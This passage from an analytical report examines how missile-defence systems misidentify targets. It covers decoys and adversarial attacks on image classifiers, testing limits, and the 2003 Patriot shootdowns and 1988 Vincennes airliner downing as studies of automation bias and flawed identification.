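### Warheads and decoys in space

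An intercontinental missile spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, where there is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones. A warhead and a much lighter decoy released together travel along almost the same path, so the defence has to tell them apart by shape, temperature or small movements. When they re-enter the atmosphere, the air slows the decoy more than the warhead. This makes the warhead easier to pick out, but by then it is close to its target.

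Confusing a warhead with a decoy usually wastes an interceptor or lets a warhead through, but it does not kill a friendly pilot. Suppose a missile releases one warhead and nine decoys. A sensor correctly identifies the warhead 90% of the time and misidentifies each decoy as a warhead 20% of the time. A second sensor has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

| Rule for firing | Objects fired at, on average | Chance of ignoring the warhead |
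|---|---|---|
| One sensor says "warhead" | 2.7 | 10% |
| Both sensors say "warhead" | 1.2 | 19% |
| Either sensor says "warhead" | 4.2 | 1% |

The second sensor lets the defence choose between saving interceptors and missing fewer warheads. If the decoys fool both sensors for the same reason, the second sensor adds nothing, and the first row applies whichever rule the defence uses.

DOT&E says the American system can defend the homeland against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures", provided all its sensors support it. It does not say publicly what counts as simple. The American Physical Society's 2025 study of missile defence predicted that the present system would cope with only the simplest attacks over the next 15 years, partly because countermeasures could defeat it.

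The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, is adding sensors to improve the system's chances. It is developing a satellite sensor to track and distinguish objects in every phase of flight. In June 2025, its Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and sent the data through a command network to the interceptor system, which simulated a launch. The test showed that the network could pass on the radar's track, but it could also have passed on a track of the wrong object if the radar had picked one.

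DOT&E finds that flight tests, ground tests and simulations have all used too few realistic countermeasures and have not adequately covered the debris from earlier interceptions. This debris clutters the sensors' view just when the defence has to decide whether to fire again. A digital simulation of the whole system could have explored many more cases, but the agency removed its funding in fiscal 2024. DOT&E writes that the system's effectiveness "cannot be fully assessed without such a tool".

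### Altered inputs to learned classifiers

Decoys and jamming also threaten learned classifiers. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make these classifiers give the wrong answer too, even when a person would hardly notice the changes. Researchers test this digitally by altering the image file, or physically by altering a real object, in which case the change has to keep working as the distance, angle and light vary.

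In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues published a digital test using small photographs of everyday things such as aircraft and cats. Their classifier correctly identified about 95% of ordinary images but only 3.5% of altered ones. Training on altered images raised accuracy on them to 46% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 87%. The same trade-off would be hard to accept in air defence, because errors on unaltered inputs would rise from about 5% to 13%, and nearly everything in the sky is an ordinary, unaltered aircraft.

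Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in the same year that such changes can also work on physical objects. They put stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier misread it in all of their laboratory images and in 85% of video frames taken from a moving car. The drop suggests that movement makes a physical alteration less effective but does not necessarily defeat it.

Adding another kind of sensor doesn't always help. In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues tested driverless-car software that combines a camera with lidar, which measures distance with a laser. They designed objects shaped to cause errors in both sensors at once, and the combined system failed to detect them more than 90% of the time. Combining the sensors didn't correct the error because the object's shape affected both measurements.

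None of these experiments used an air defence radar, and their percentages should not be applied to one. A radar sees an aircraft from much further away, usually over many successive looks, and an attacker may know little about the classifier. The driving result is still a useful warning for testing a network. Testers who deceive one sensor at a time will find that the others correct it, so they also need to try a single deception that affects all the sensors together. They also need to include evidence that does not pass through any classifier, such as a pilot's view from alongside.

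### How a test range differs from combat

In a live missile test, crews know that an attack is coming, and the target really is hostile. The test also needs empty airspace, so there are no airliners to confuse with the target. Masinsin estimated that in a typical region, by contrast, about 90% of air traffic is commercial.

DOT&E also reports that the Missile Defense Agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new ability rather than recreate a realistic attack. This is sensible for developing equipment, because engineers can tell what caused a failure, but it is a poor way to find errors that arise only when several systems are busy at once, such as two units swapping a label while both are under attack.

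Testers can reproduce some of the confusion. The follow-up trial of IBCS includes long periods with live aircraft as well as simulated attacks. To test a radar-warning device for helicopters, the Army flew two Apaches close to Los Angeles and checked how the city's radio signals affected it. Operators could similarly use an air defence network to monitor busy civilian airspace for months, with its launchers disconnected, and count every false hostile label. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* asks for more open-air range space and better connections between ranges, so that testers can assess air, land and sea systems together.

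Combat is more realistic than testing, but it doesn't always produce usable data. The agency analysed how its systems performed in recent fighting, including the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025, and used the results to improve software and procedures. Ukraine has used Patriot against Russian missiles and aircraft for years, but DOT&E, the test office, says it has no access to the US Army's data on Patriot's performance there.

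The office also has fewer people to watch the tests that do take place. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that staff cuts since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). DOT&E staff observed five of the 22 missile defence test events that the office lists for fiscal 2025.

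## The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews faced a few enemy missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft, conditions that test ranges rarely reproduce. Within eleven days, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar, and another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in these incidents. Official investigators examined all three, but the Defense Science Board found the data often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

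### A Tornado that looked like a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Britain), Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members.

The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals. The Tornado appeared to be coming straight at them and did not reply to an IFF query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The ministry does not name the operating mode, but it describes the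 crew deciding and then firing, which suggests that a person approved the shot.

The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending to land met them. The inquiry argued that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

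The computer had classified the track as a missile partly because there was no reply to the IFF query, so the silence gave the crew no independent check on that label. A working encrypted reply (Mode 4) would have prevented both the label and the shot.

The Tornado's IFF transponder had probably lost power. Ground crew had tested it before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. Some power failures caused no cockpit warning, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft with broken IFF.

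The Patriot battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the fault that disabled Mode 4 had left Mode 1 working, which is doubtful if the whole transponder had lost power.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's path changed. But the crew had reason not to wait, because they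 believed a missile was about to hit their radar.

Some early reports blamed the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a claim that the Tornado had missed the zone reserved for returning aircraft. The inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures. Those procedures did not take the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

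### An F-16 that attacked a Patriot

A day or two later, a Patriot radar near Najaf locked on to an American F-16. (NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* gives the date as 24 March, while Bertuccelli (2004), in slides for an MIT course, gives 25 March.) The pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft, assumed the radar was Iraqi, and fired an anti-radiation missile. In the only such attack on a Patriot in these incidents, the missile wrecked the radar but hurt nobody.

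According to Government Executive, the Patriot had mistakenly identified the F-16 as an enemy, and its crew had left it in automatic mode while they took cover. If so, nobody was at the console to check the identification or stop a launch. The Patriot did not fire, though, and it was the pilot who decided to shoot. The accounts include no timings for either side.

Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes another F-16 pilot's complaint that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis". The Air Force insisted that the attack was a mistake, but frequent false alarms from friendly radars could have made pilots quicker to fire on one. A shared air picture that showed the pilot where the friendly radars were might have prevented the attack, but the Patriot's own picture was wrong too.

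### Missiles that were not there

In the weeks before the invasion, Patriot screens in Kuwait began showing ballistic missiles that did not exist. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) recounts his time as a Texas television reporter embedded with the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery, the unit later involved in the F/A-18 shootdown. Once, soldiers were watching the symbol of an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

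Patriot sometimes misidentified a real aircraft as a missile, but more often it showed a missile where there was nothing. One officer reported the problem up the chain of command every day. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not use it to practise telling them from real ones.

A Patriot battery in Jordan had the same problem before the war. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, though doing so could have reduced the problem. Nobody warned the pilots flying over the batteries either.

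Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, attributes the false track in the F/A-18 case to electromagnetic interference. In general, interference can imitate a missile because a radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. Each extra microsecond adds 150 metres, so if the receiver mistakes a stray signal for an echo, a 10-microsecond delay in that signal makes the imaginary object appear 1.5 km further away. If the delay then changes by 10 microseconds every second, perhaps because a second radar is sending pulses at a slightly different rate, the object appears to move at 1,500 metres per second, a speed that a ballistic missile can reach but no aircraft in the war did.

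John Pike, of the research group GlobalSecurity, gave Riggs another explanation, that each radar reported its own track and this confused the computer. Duplicate tracks were common, as the 1999 exercise had shown. But a duplicate of a jet should still move at a jet's speed, so duplication alone doesn't explain why the computer labelled tracks as missiles.

### How an order to get ready became a launch

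Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another pilot were flying their F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission. Their route passed the Karbala Gap, an approach to Baghdad, where the battalion was protecting American troops and expected Iraqi missiles with chemical warheads.

An E-3 radar aircraft was tracking both jets and reporting them as friendly. According to CNA (2018), Patriot was also tracking them but listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the E-3's, so the friendly identification was not attached to the tracks that the Patriot crews would use. The system then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending.

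The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command's investigation into the shootdown. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

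Riggs, who had left the battalion by then, relied on unnamed sources for what the second battery, Echo, saw. They said Echo's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. The Patriots launched before anyone opened the page of data on the track, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

Perhaps nobody intended to launch the missiles at that moment. Hawley explains that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that officers could take a second look before firing. The batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but they could not fire while their launchers were on standby. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare.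 The computer already had a hostile track and was authorised to fire, so when the launchers became ready, the first available one fired automatically.

Hawley writes that the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. According to CNA, the launch came a few seconds after the order. The Washington Post does not separate the order from the launch, and writes that the command centre "ordered that two missiles be launched". According to the investigation, as quoted by NBC News, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and soldiers violated the procedures for doing so.

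In semi-automatic mode, preparing the launchers and deciding to fire would have been separate steps. On 2 April, a single order did both, although its wording still suggested only preparation.

White reported the launches by radio and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. Within those seconds, the officer would have had to notice an unexpected launch, realise that the target was not a missile, and give the order to abort. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

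About 100 miles further south, another battery, Alpha, saw the second F/A-18's track change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". Riggs' sources say Alpha had orders to launch, but it was further from the apparent threat and had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and held fire. The second pilot returned safely.

### One jet or a false track beside it

The accounts differ on what the Patriot crews saw on their screens. Central Command and CNA describe a real jet with the wrong classification, while Hawley describes a track that was produced by interference and corresponded to no real object. In his version, the interceptor reached the predicted position, switched on its seeker, found no missile, and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

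Whether a careful operator could have caught the error depends on what caused it. If the computer had misclassified a real jet, the operator might have seen a jet's speed on the data page and recognised the mistake. If interference had created a false track, the page might have shown a missile's speed, and checking it would have made the operator more confident that the track was a missile. In that case, matching the E-3's friendly label to the jet would not have removed the separate false track.

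Two details favour the first version. Riggs' sources say the command centre's screen showed one missile and one unknown track, as it would for a misclassified jet and its wingman. They also say the wingman's track was later labelled a missile, and that Alpha's officers recognised the problem from its flight data. But those sources are anonymous, and two jets close together can appear as one track. Interference could also have corrupted the measurements of a real jet, which would make both versions partly right. The battalion's data recorders, which might have settled the question, were not working.

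### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board put poor identification first. It said that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough to fix it. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, one reason was that so many units had queried aircraft in earlier exercises that the aircraft's transponders became overloaded. The briefing recommended relying more on procedures, such as safe zones for friendly aircraft. However, the Tornado had followed its procedures and was still shot down, so procedures protect aircraft only if the planners who write them know where the batteries are.

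The Board's second and third criticisms were that the air defence systems shared too little information and that Patriot operated too automatically when many friendly aircraft were flying, so it wanted operators to have more control. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had some control and about a minute to use it, but they lacked evidence that would have exposed the mistake. The Board's recommendations therefore depend on one another, because an operator who has more control but sees the same misleading information may well approve the same shot.

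Central Command and the British Ministry of Defence agreed on most of the facts of the Tornado case but emphasised different causes. The Pentagon's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported Central Command's view that the transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that investigators found no negligence. The RAF inquiry also listed the transponder, but five of its eight contributory factors concerned Patriot: the broad classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

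The inquiry concluded that the crew were fully trained, but that their training covered recognising generic threats, not spotting false alarms or the weapons that Iraq had. A British press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database called the crew inexperienced. Both descriptions can be true, since soldiers can finish a course without having dealt with a confusing track.

In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was nuclear attack. Patriot works in crowded airspace, but its automatic mode still gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised against using that mode. The system's apparent success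 against Iraqi missiles in 1991 changed the Army's attitude.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls the first step towards the shootdowns "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether people could do it. Several operational tests then revealed that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem or build warnings about it into training. Instead, Patriot's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions, and its own investigators criticised its training as "rote drills".

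Hawley had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on automatic operation. That warning makes his explanation more convincing than one written only after the event, but it doesn't prove that every part of the explanation applied in both shootdowns.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had testified to Congress about Patriot's failures in 1991, was a harsher, outside critic. He told Riggs that the Patriot organisation had "a long history of failing to fix problems and failing to acknowledge problems", and that its knowledge of the false tracks raised questions of negligence. Postol's earlier dispute with the Army was about whether Patriot hit its targets. NBC News reports that the military and Raytheon had claimed success rates of up to 80% in 1991, but congressional auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Iraqi missiles. That history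 is evidence that the Army could misjudge the system's performance, but it does not explain what created the false tracks in 2003. Hawley's account of the ignored tests supports Postol's complaint more directly.

These explanations lead to different remedies. The table compares their likely effects, using the RAF inquiry's judgements for the Tornado where it made them.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
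|---|---|---|
| Working IFF on both sides | Would have prevented the shot | Uncertain if interference created the track |
| Narrower criteria for labelling missiles | Would probably have prevented it | Uncertain, because the false track may have looked like a real missile |
| A full connection to the network | Might have prevented it | The battery was connected, but its network confirmed the error |
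| Separate approval for each shot | Little effect, since the Patriot crew chose to fire | Would have prevented the accidental launch, but the crew might have approved a shot anyway |
| More time to examine the track | Would probably have prevented it | Might have prevented it, as Alpha's decision suggests |

More time is the only remedy in the table that looks promising in both cases, but it is the hardest to provide when the missile might be real.

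### How much was automation bias

An investigator who attributes either shootdown to automation bias needs evidence that the crew had reason to doubt the system's classification of the aircraft and failed to make a useful check that was available.

In the Tornado case, the evidence that the crew trusted the system too much is thin. The system queried IFF and got no reply, which was consistent with a missile. The Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture, and the inquiry does not mention any earlier false alarms that should have made them suspicious of an anti-radiation missile label. They could have watched the track for more of the minute they had, but they had been trained to fire early. Most of the blame lies with the design, the doctrine and the missing equipment. The clearest sign of excessive trust is in the training, where crews were taught to rely on the system but not prepared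 for its mistakes.

The evidence of automation bias is stronger in the F/A-18 case because the battalion had been seeing false missiles for weeks. According to CNA, the operator who gave the order had not examined the track data or kept up with the available information on the jets, including that they had been identified as friendly. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

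However, the crews did not believe every missile symbol. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were at least 200, and only the one on 2 April led to a shot, fewer than 1% ended in a launch. Many probably vanished by themselves or appeared when nobody could have fired, so that figure doesn't measure how well people checked the tracks. It does suggest that the fatal track differed from the others, and Riggs' sources say that it looked unlike any false track the soldiers had seen and that several batteries were tracking it.

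The operators therefore seem to have used agreement between batteries to test whether a missile was real. This test works well when batteries make errors independently, but these batteries used the same kind of radar and similar software, and may have suffered the same interference. If each jet had a one in 10,000 chance of appearing as a missile and the errors were independent, two particular jets flying together would both appear as missiles only once in 100 million flights. Both F/A-18s appeared as missiles within a short time on the same night, and Echo's radar showed 15 false missiles at once the next day. These clusters of errors almost certainly had a common cause, so a second battery's report added much less evidence than the operators thought.

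Automation bias can explain why the tactical director believed that a missile was coming, but not why his order launched the interceptors. Psychologists call the second mistake a mode error, in which a person gives a command that would be harmless in one mode while the machine is in another. Commanders had made this error possible by leaving the system in automatic mode and relying on launcher status to keep it from firing. Even a sceptical officer could have ordered the launchers to ready to gain time for checking, and the interceptors would still have launched.

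The two shootdowns also support both claims about networks. Better connections might have saved the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, the network carried a false label and made it more convincing, while the correct label from the E-3 failed to reach the right track. A day later, Echo lost contact with the command centre while its radar was showing the 15 missiles. It had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs' sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The isolated crew made the right decision because they had learned to doubt the display, but the same doubt could have been disastrous if one of the missiles had been real.

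### Two engagements out of eleven

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units during the main fighting, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Later writers often repeat the 18% figure. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a short article about a CBS television investigation, gives three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses. The third is presumably the F-16 incident, but the aircraft fired in that case, so Hawley's count is a better measure of mistaken Patriot shots.

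Two events are too few for a precise estimate. If every engagement had the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%. That assumption is doubtful, since commanders changed the procedures after the first shootdown.

The percentage also depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriots had engaged 90 missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%, with just as many airmen dead. Patriots also did not fire at six missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The chance of a wrong shot per friendly flight is a more useful measure of the danger to pilots, and it was very low. The 18% figure measures only how often a Patriot launch in this war was a mistake.

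The two shootdowns cannot show which cause contributed most, because each combined several failures and there is no comparable set of engagements in which only one of those failures was present. Patriot's successes against missiles are little help either. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, which is good evidence that Patriot could hit those missiles but not that it could distinguish a jet from a missile.

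After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out whether the Air Force could have given permission in time.

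## Two Aegis cruisers: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Missing equipment and poor connections help explain the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq. Aegis cruisers have long-range radars and exchange tracks with nearby ships, but two Aegis cruisers have also shot down the wrong aircraft. In 1988 USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2024 USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet and narrowly missed another.

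The times given here for both cases are in Zulu, the military name for Coordinated Universal Time.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In the summer of 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, US warships were escorting merchant ships through the Persian Gulf. Iraq had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before, and American commanders had since told captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In late June Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

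Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructs the morning of 3 July from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Zulu time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0643 | Vincennes and another US warship open fire on Iranian gunboats |
| 0647 | Iran Air 655 takes off for Dubai; Aegis detects it 47 miles away, sending a civilian IFF code, and numbers the track 4474 |
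| 0648 | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft as track 4131, and Vincennes adopts that number |
| 0649 | Vincennes begins radio warnings |
| 0650 | An operator sees a military IFF code and announces a possible F-14 |
| 0651 | Vincennes asks its headquarters to agree to a shot at 20 miles; headquarters agrees but wants a warning first |
| 0652 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles, and the captain decides to wait |
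| About 0653:45 | The captain begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 0654:05 | He turns the firing key |
| 0654:43 | Two missiles hit the airliner, 8 miles away and still climbing at 13,500 feet |

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, noted in his review of the report that the captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute to decide. Rogers was also running a gun battle. One of his two main guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks around the crew.

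### How an airliner became an F-14

Standing instructions required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had a suspicious label before anybody on Vincennes made a mistake. Crist said after the shootdown that he would have the instructions corrected.

The F-14 label came from a single IFF reading. An operator at a separate IFF console saw a reply in Mode 2, which military aircraft use, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced it over the internal voice circuit, and another crew member added the tag "F-14" to the track on the large screen. The main Aegis computer recorded only a civilian Mode 3 code, 6760, from this aircraft.

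The reply probably came from a different aircraft. The operator had set his console to listen at the distance of Bandar Abbas, and the setting stayed there as the airliner flew away. By 0650 the airliner was 34 miles from the ship and the runway 47, so the console may have picked up a military aircraft parked at the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal unusually far. Crist called this plausible, while Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* presents it as what happened.

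The crew did check whether the aircraft could be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, a sailor looked at the published flight schedule and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight had left 27 minutes late.

The screen also made the airliner's course look odd. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the air-warfare officer's display showed it as a single line, slightly to one side of the true centre. The airliner was 3 or 4 miles from the centre, well inside its airway. Rogers thought this was unusual because the airliners he had seen in the Gulf kept close to the middle.

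Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed other reasons to suspect the aircraft. It had taken off from a military airfield, it was heading straight for the ship, and it did not answer warnings. An ordinary airliner would probably have looked the same, in which case even all three signs together were no evidence of an attack. Vincennes had manoeuvred to within a mile of the airway's centre line, so any flight to Dubai would have come almost straight at it. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military frequency, some addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". The other four went out on the civilian distress frequency, and if the airline pilots were not listening to it, they would not have answered those either.

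The ship's sensors detected no fighter radar, another clue that the aircraft was an airliner. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because of this, although his air-warfare adviser wanted to shoot. At the aircraft's speed of about 380 knots, waiting until it was 12 miles away gained him about 75 seconds. During that time or earlier, an officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft; Fogarty places the remark at about 0651. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he fired, he was told that the aircraft was diving at his ship.

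### A climb reported as a dive

The tapes show the airliner climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it. Several of the crew remembered something different.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude that operators remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| At firing | more than 12,000 feet | 6,000 to 8,000 feet |

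The reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out the aircraft's range and altitude whenever there was a gap on the voice circuit. By the end he was shouting. Crist writes that the petty officer reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile. At that rate, an aircraft 12 miles away at 12,000 feet would reach sea level at the ship, so he was describing something very like an attack. His own console would have shown the altitude rising.

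Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. In his endorsement of the report, Crist quotes an expert, whose name the Pentagon removed, as suggesting "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of a story may unconsciously replace facts that don't fit it. The petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking. The expert wrote that under stress and fatigue "the mind may reject incongruent data".

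This fits his behaviour well, but it would also fit almost any error that made the aircraft seem more dangerous. It doesn't explain why several people remembered altitudes close to 7,800 feet. They may have influenced one another, since Crowe noted that three others supported the petty officer's belief but had not clearly reached it independently. A simpler possibility is that some of the crew remembered a real reading but placed it a minute too early, since the tapes show that Aegis displayed the airliner descending through that altitude only after the missiles hit. That can't explain the reports of a dive before the launch.

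Some operators may have started from an altitude that was too high. One remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles, when the aircraft was at 8,400. If he believed that at the time and then correctly read 11,000 feet at 15 miles, he would have concluded that the aircraft was descending. The consoles showed the current altitude as a number, so he had to remember the previous one to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

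Crowe and Crist disagreed about whether the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still attack. He also thought the F-14 label made little difference, since the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile" without it. If he was right, the crew could have read every instrument correctly and still shot down the airliner, and the standing instruction was more dangerous than any operator's mistake. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". His view is supported by the fact that Rogers had already held fire once because a sign of attack was missing. A correct report that the aircraft was still climbing might have persuaded Rogers to wait again.

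### Another aircraft called 4474

The wrong figures may have come from the data link. At 0648 Vincennes had dropped the track number 4474 and begun calling the airliner 4131. Three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined Link 11, the data link in use that day, and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. Anyone who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could then have typed in that number and received accurate data on the strike aircraft instead.

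*The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School written more than five years after the shootdown, examines this mix-up as an explanation for the reports of a descent. The tapes offer some support for it. At 0652 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later said they had seen the approaching aircraft at 7,800 feet, and they remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, whereas the airliner was flying at about 380.

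The match in speed is striking, but a mistaken memory alone could have produced it. An operator on Sides remembered the airliner doing 480 knots, although nobody has suggested that he had the wrong track. The timing is a bigger problem. Track 4474 vanished from the system before 0654, about 40 seconds after it was called up. At 0654 the aircraft was still 12 miles away, and the petty officer testified that he reported the descent at 11, 10 and 9 miles, so he can't have been reading the other aircraft's altitude from a live track by then.

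The tapes can't show whether Rogers or his adviser called up the old number, because the system kept no recoverable record of what they did at their consoles. Rogers seldom used his console to read track data, so the mix-up would more likely have reached him by voice, after one person asked about 4474 and another looked it up. Both explanations could apply. One wrong reading from the other aircraft could have started the belief that the airliner was descending, and the crew's expectation of an attack could have sustained it after the track had gone. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

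### Trust in people more than in the computer

Time magazine reported in 1988, from a leak of Fogarty's findings, that he had blamed the men rather than the machines. Crowe agreed that Aegis had worked as designed, and added that nobody had advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. But because the large screens could not show altitude as it changed, he suggested that they at least show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

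In the last minute the crew acted against correct information from the computer, but more from neglect than from algorithm aversion. Rogers relied on his air-warfare adviser, who did not check the console in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. The adviser later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. He relied on the petty officer. This resembles the information cascades in the models, with three people in one room repeating one person's judgement. It also fits the West Point result that cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI.

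The F-14 label is a better example of automation bias, although a person created it. The operator trusted one brief reading on his console. Once his identification was in the computer, Crist wrote, it became "positive, authoritative". Other crew members saw an F-14 tag on the screen but no sign that it depended on a reading that never appeared again.

Rogers had unintentionally removed one check. For this deployment he moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and gave that officer's old post to someone with much less experience. The tapes show the replacement struggling with the firing procedure. Another operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles, and the system rejected the request each time because the replacement had not completed his part of the sequence.

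Another ship on the network could have checked Vincennes's identification. Some of the crew of Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the civilian code and the climb and thought the aircraft was taking pilgrims to Mecca. They remembered telling their tactical officer, who did not recall it. The captain of Sides also decided the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to him and F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. Fogarty's timeline contains no message passing either judgement to Vincennes.

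The replies Vincennes did get added little information. Its headquarters agreed to the shot without time to verify what Vincennes had reported. When the petty officer reported the F-14 by radio to the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, the carrier answered that it held the track too. Forrestal's radar aircraft never detected the airliner with its own sensors, so the carrier probably had only the track that Vincennes itself had sent over the data link.

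### Two jets labelled as missiles

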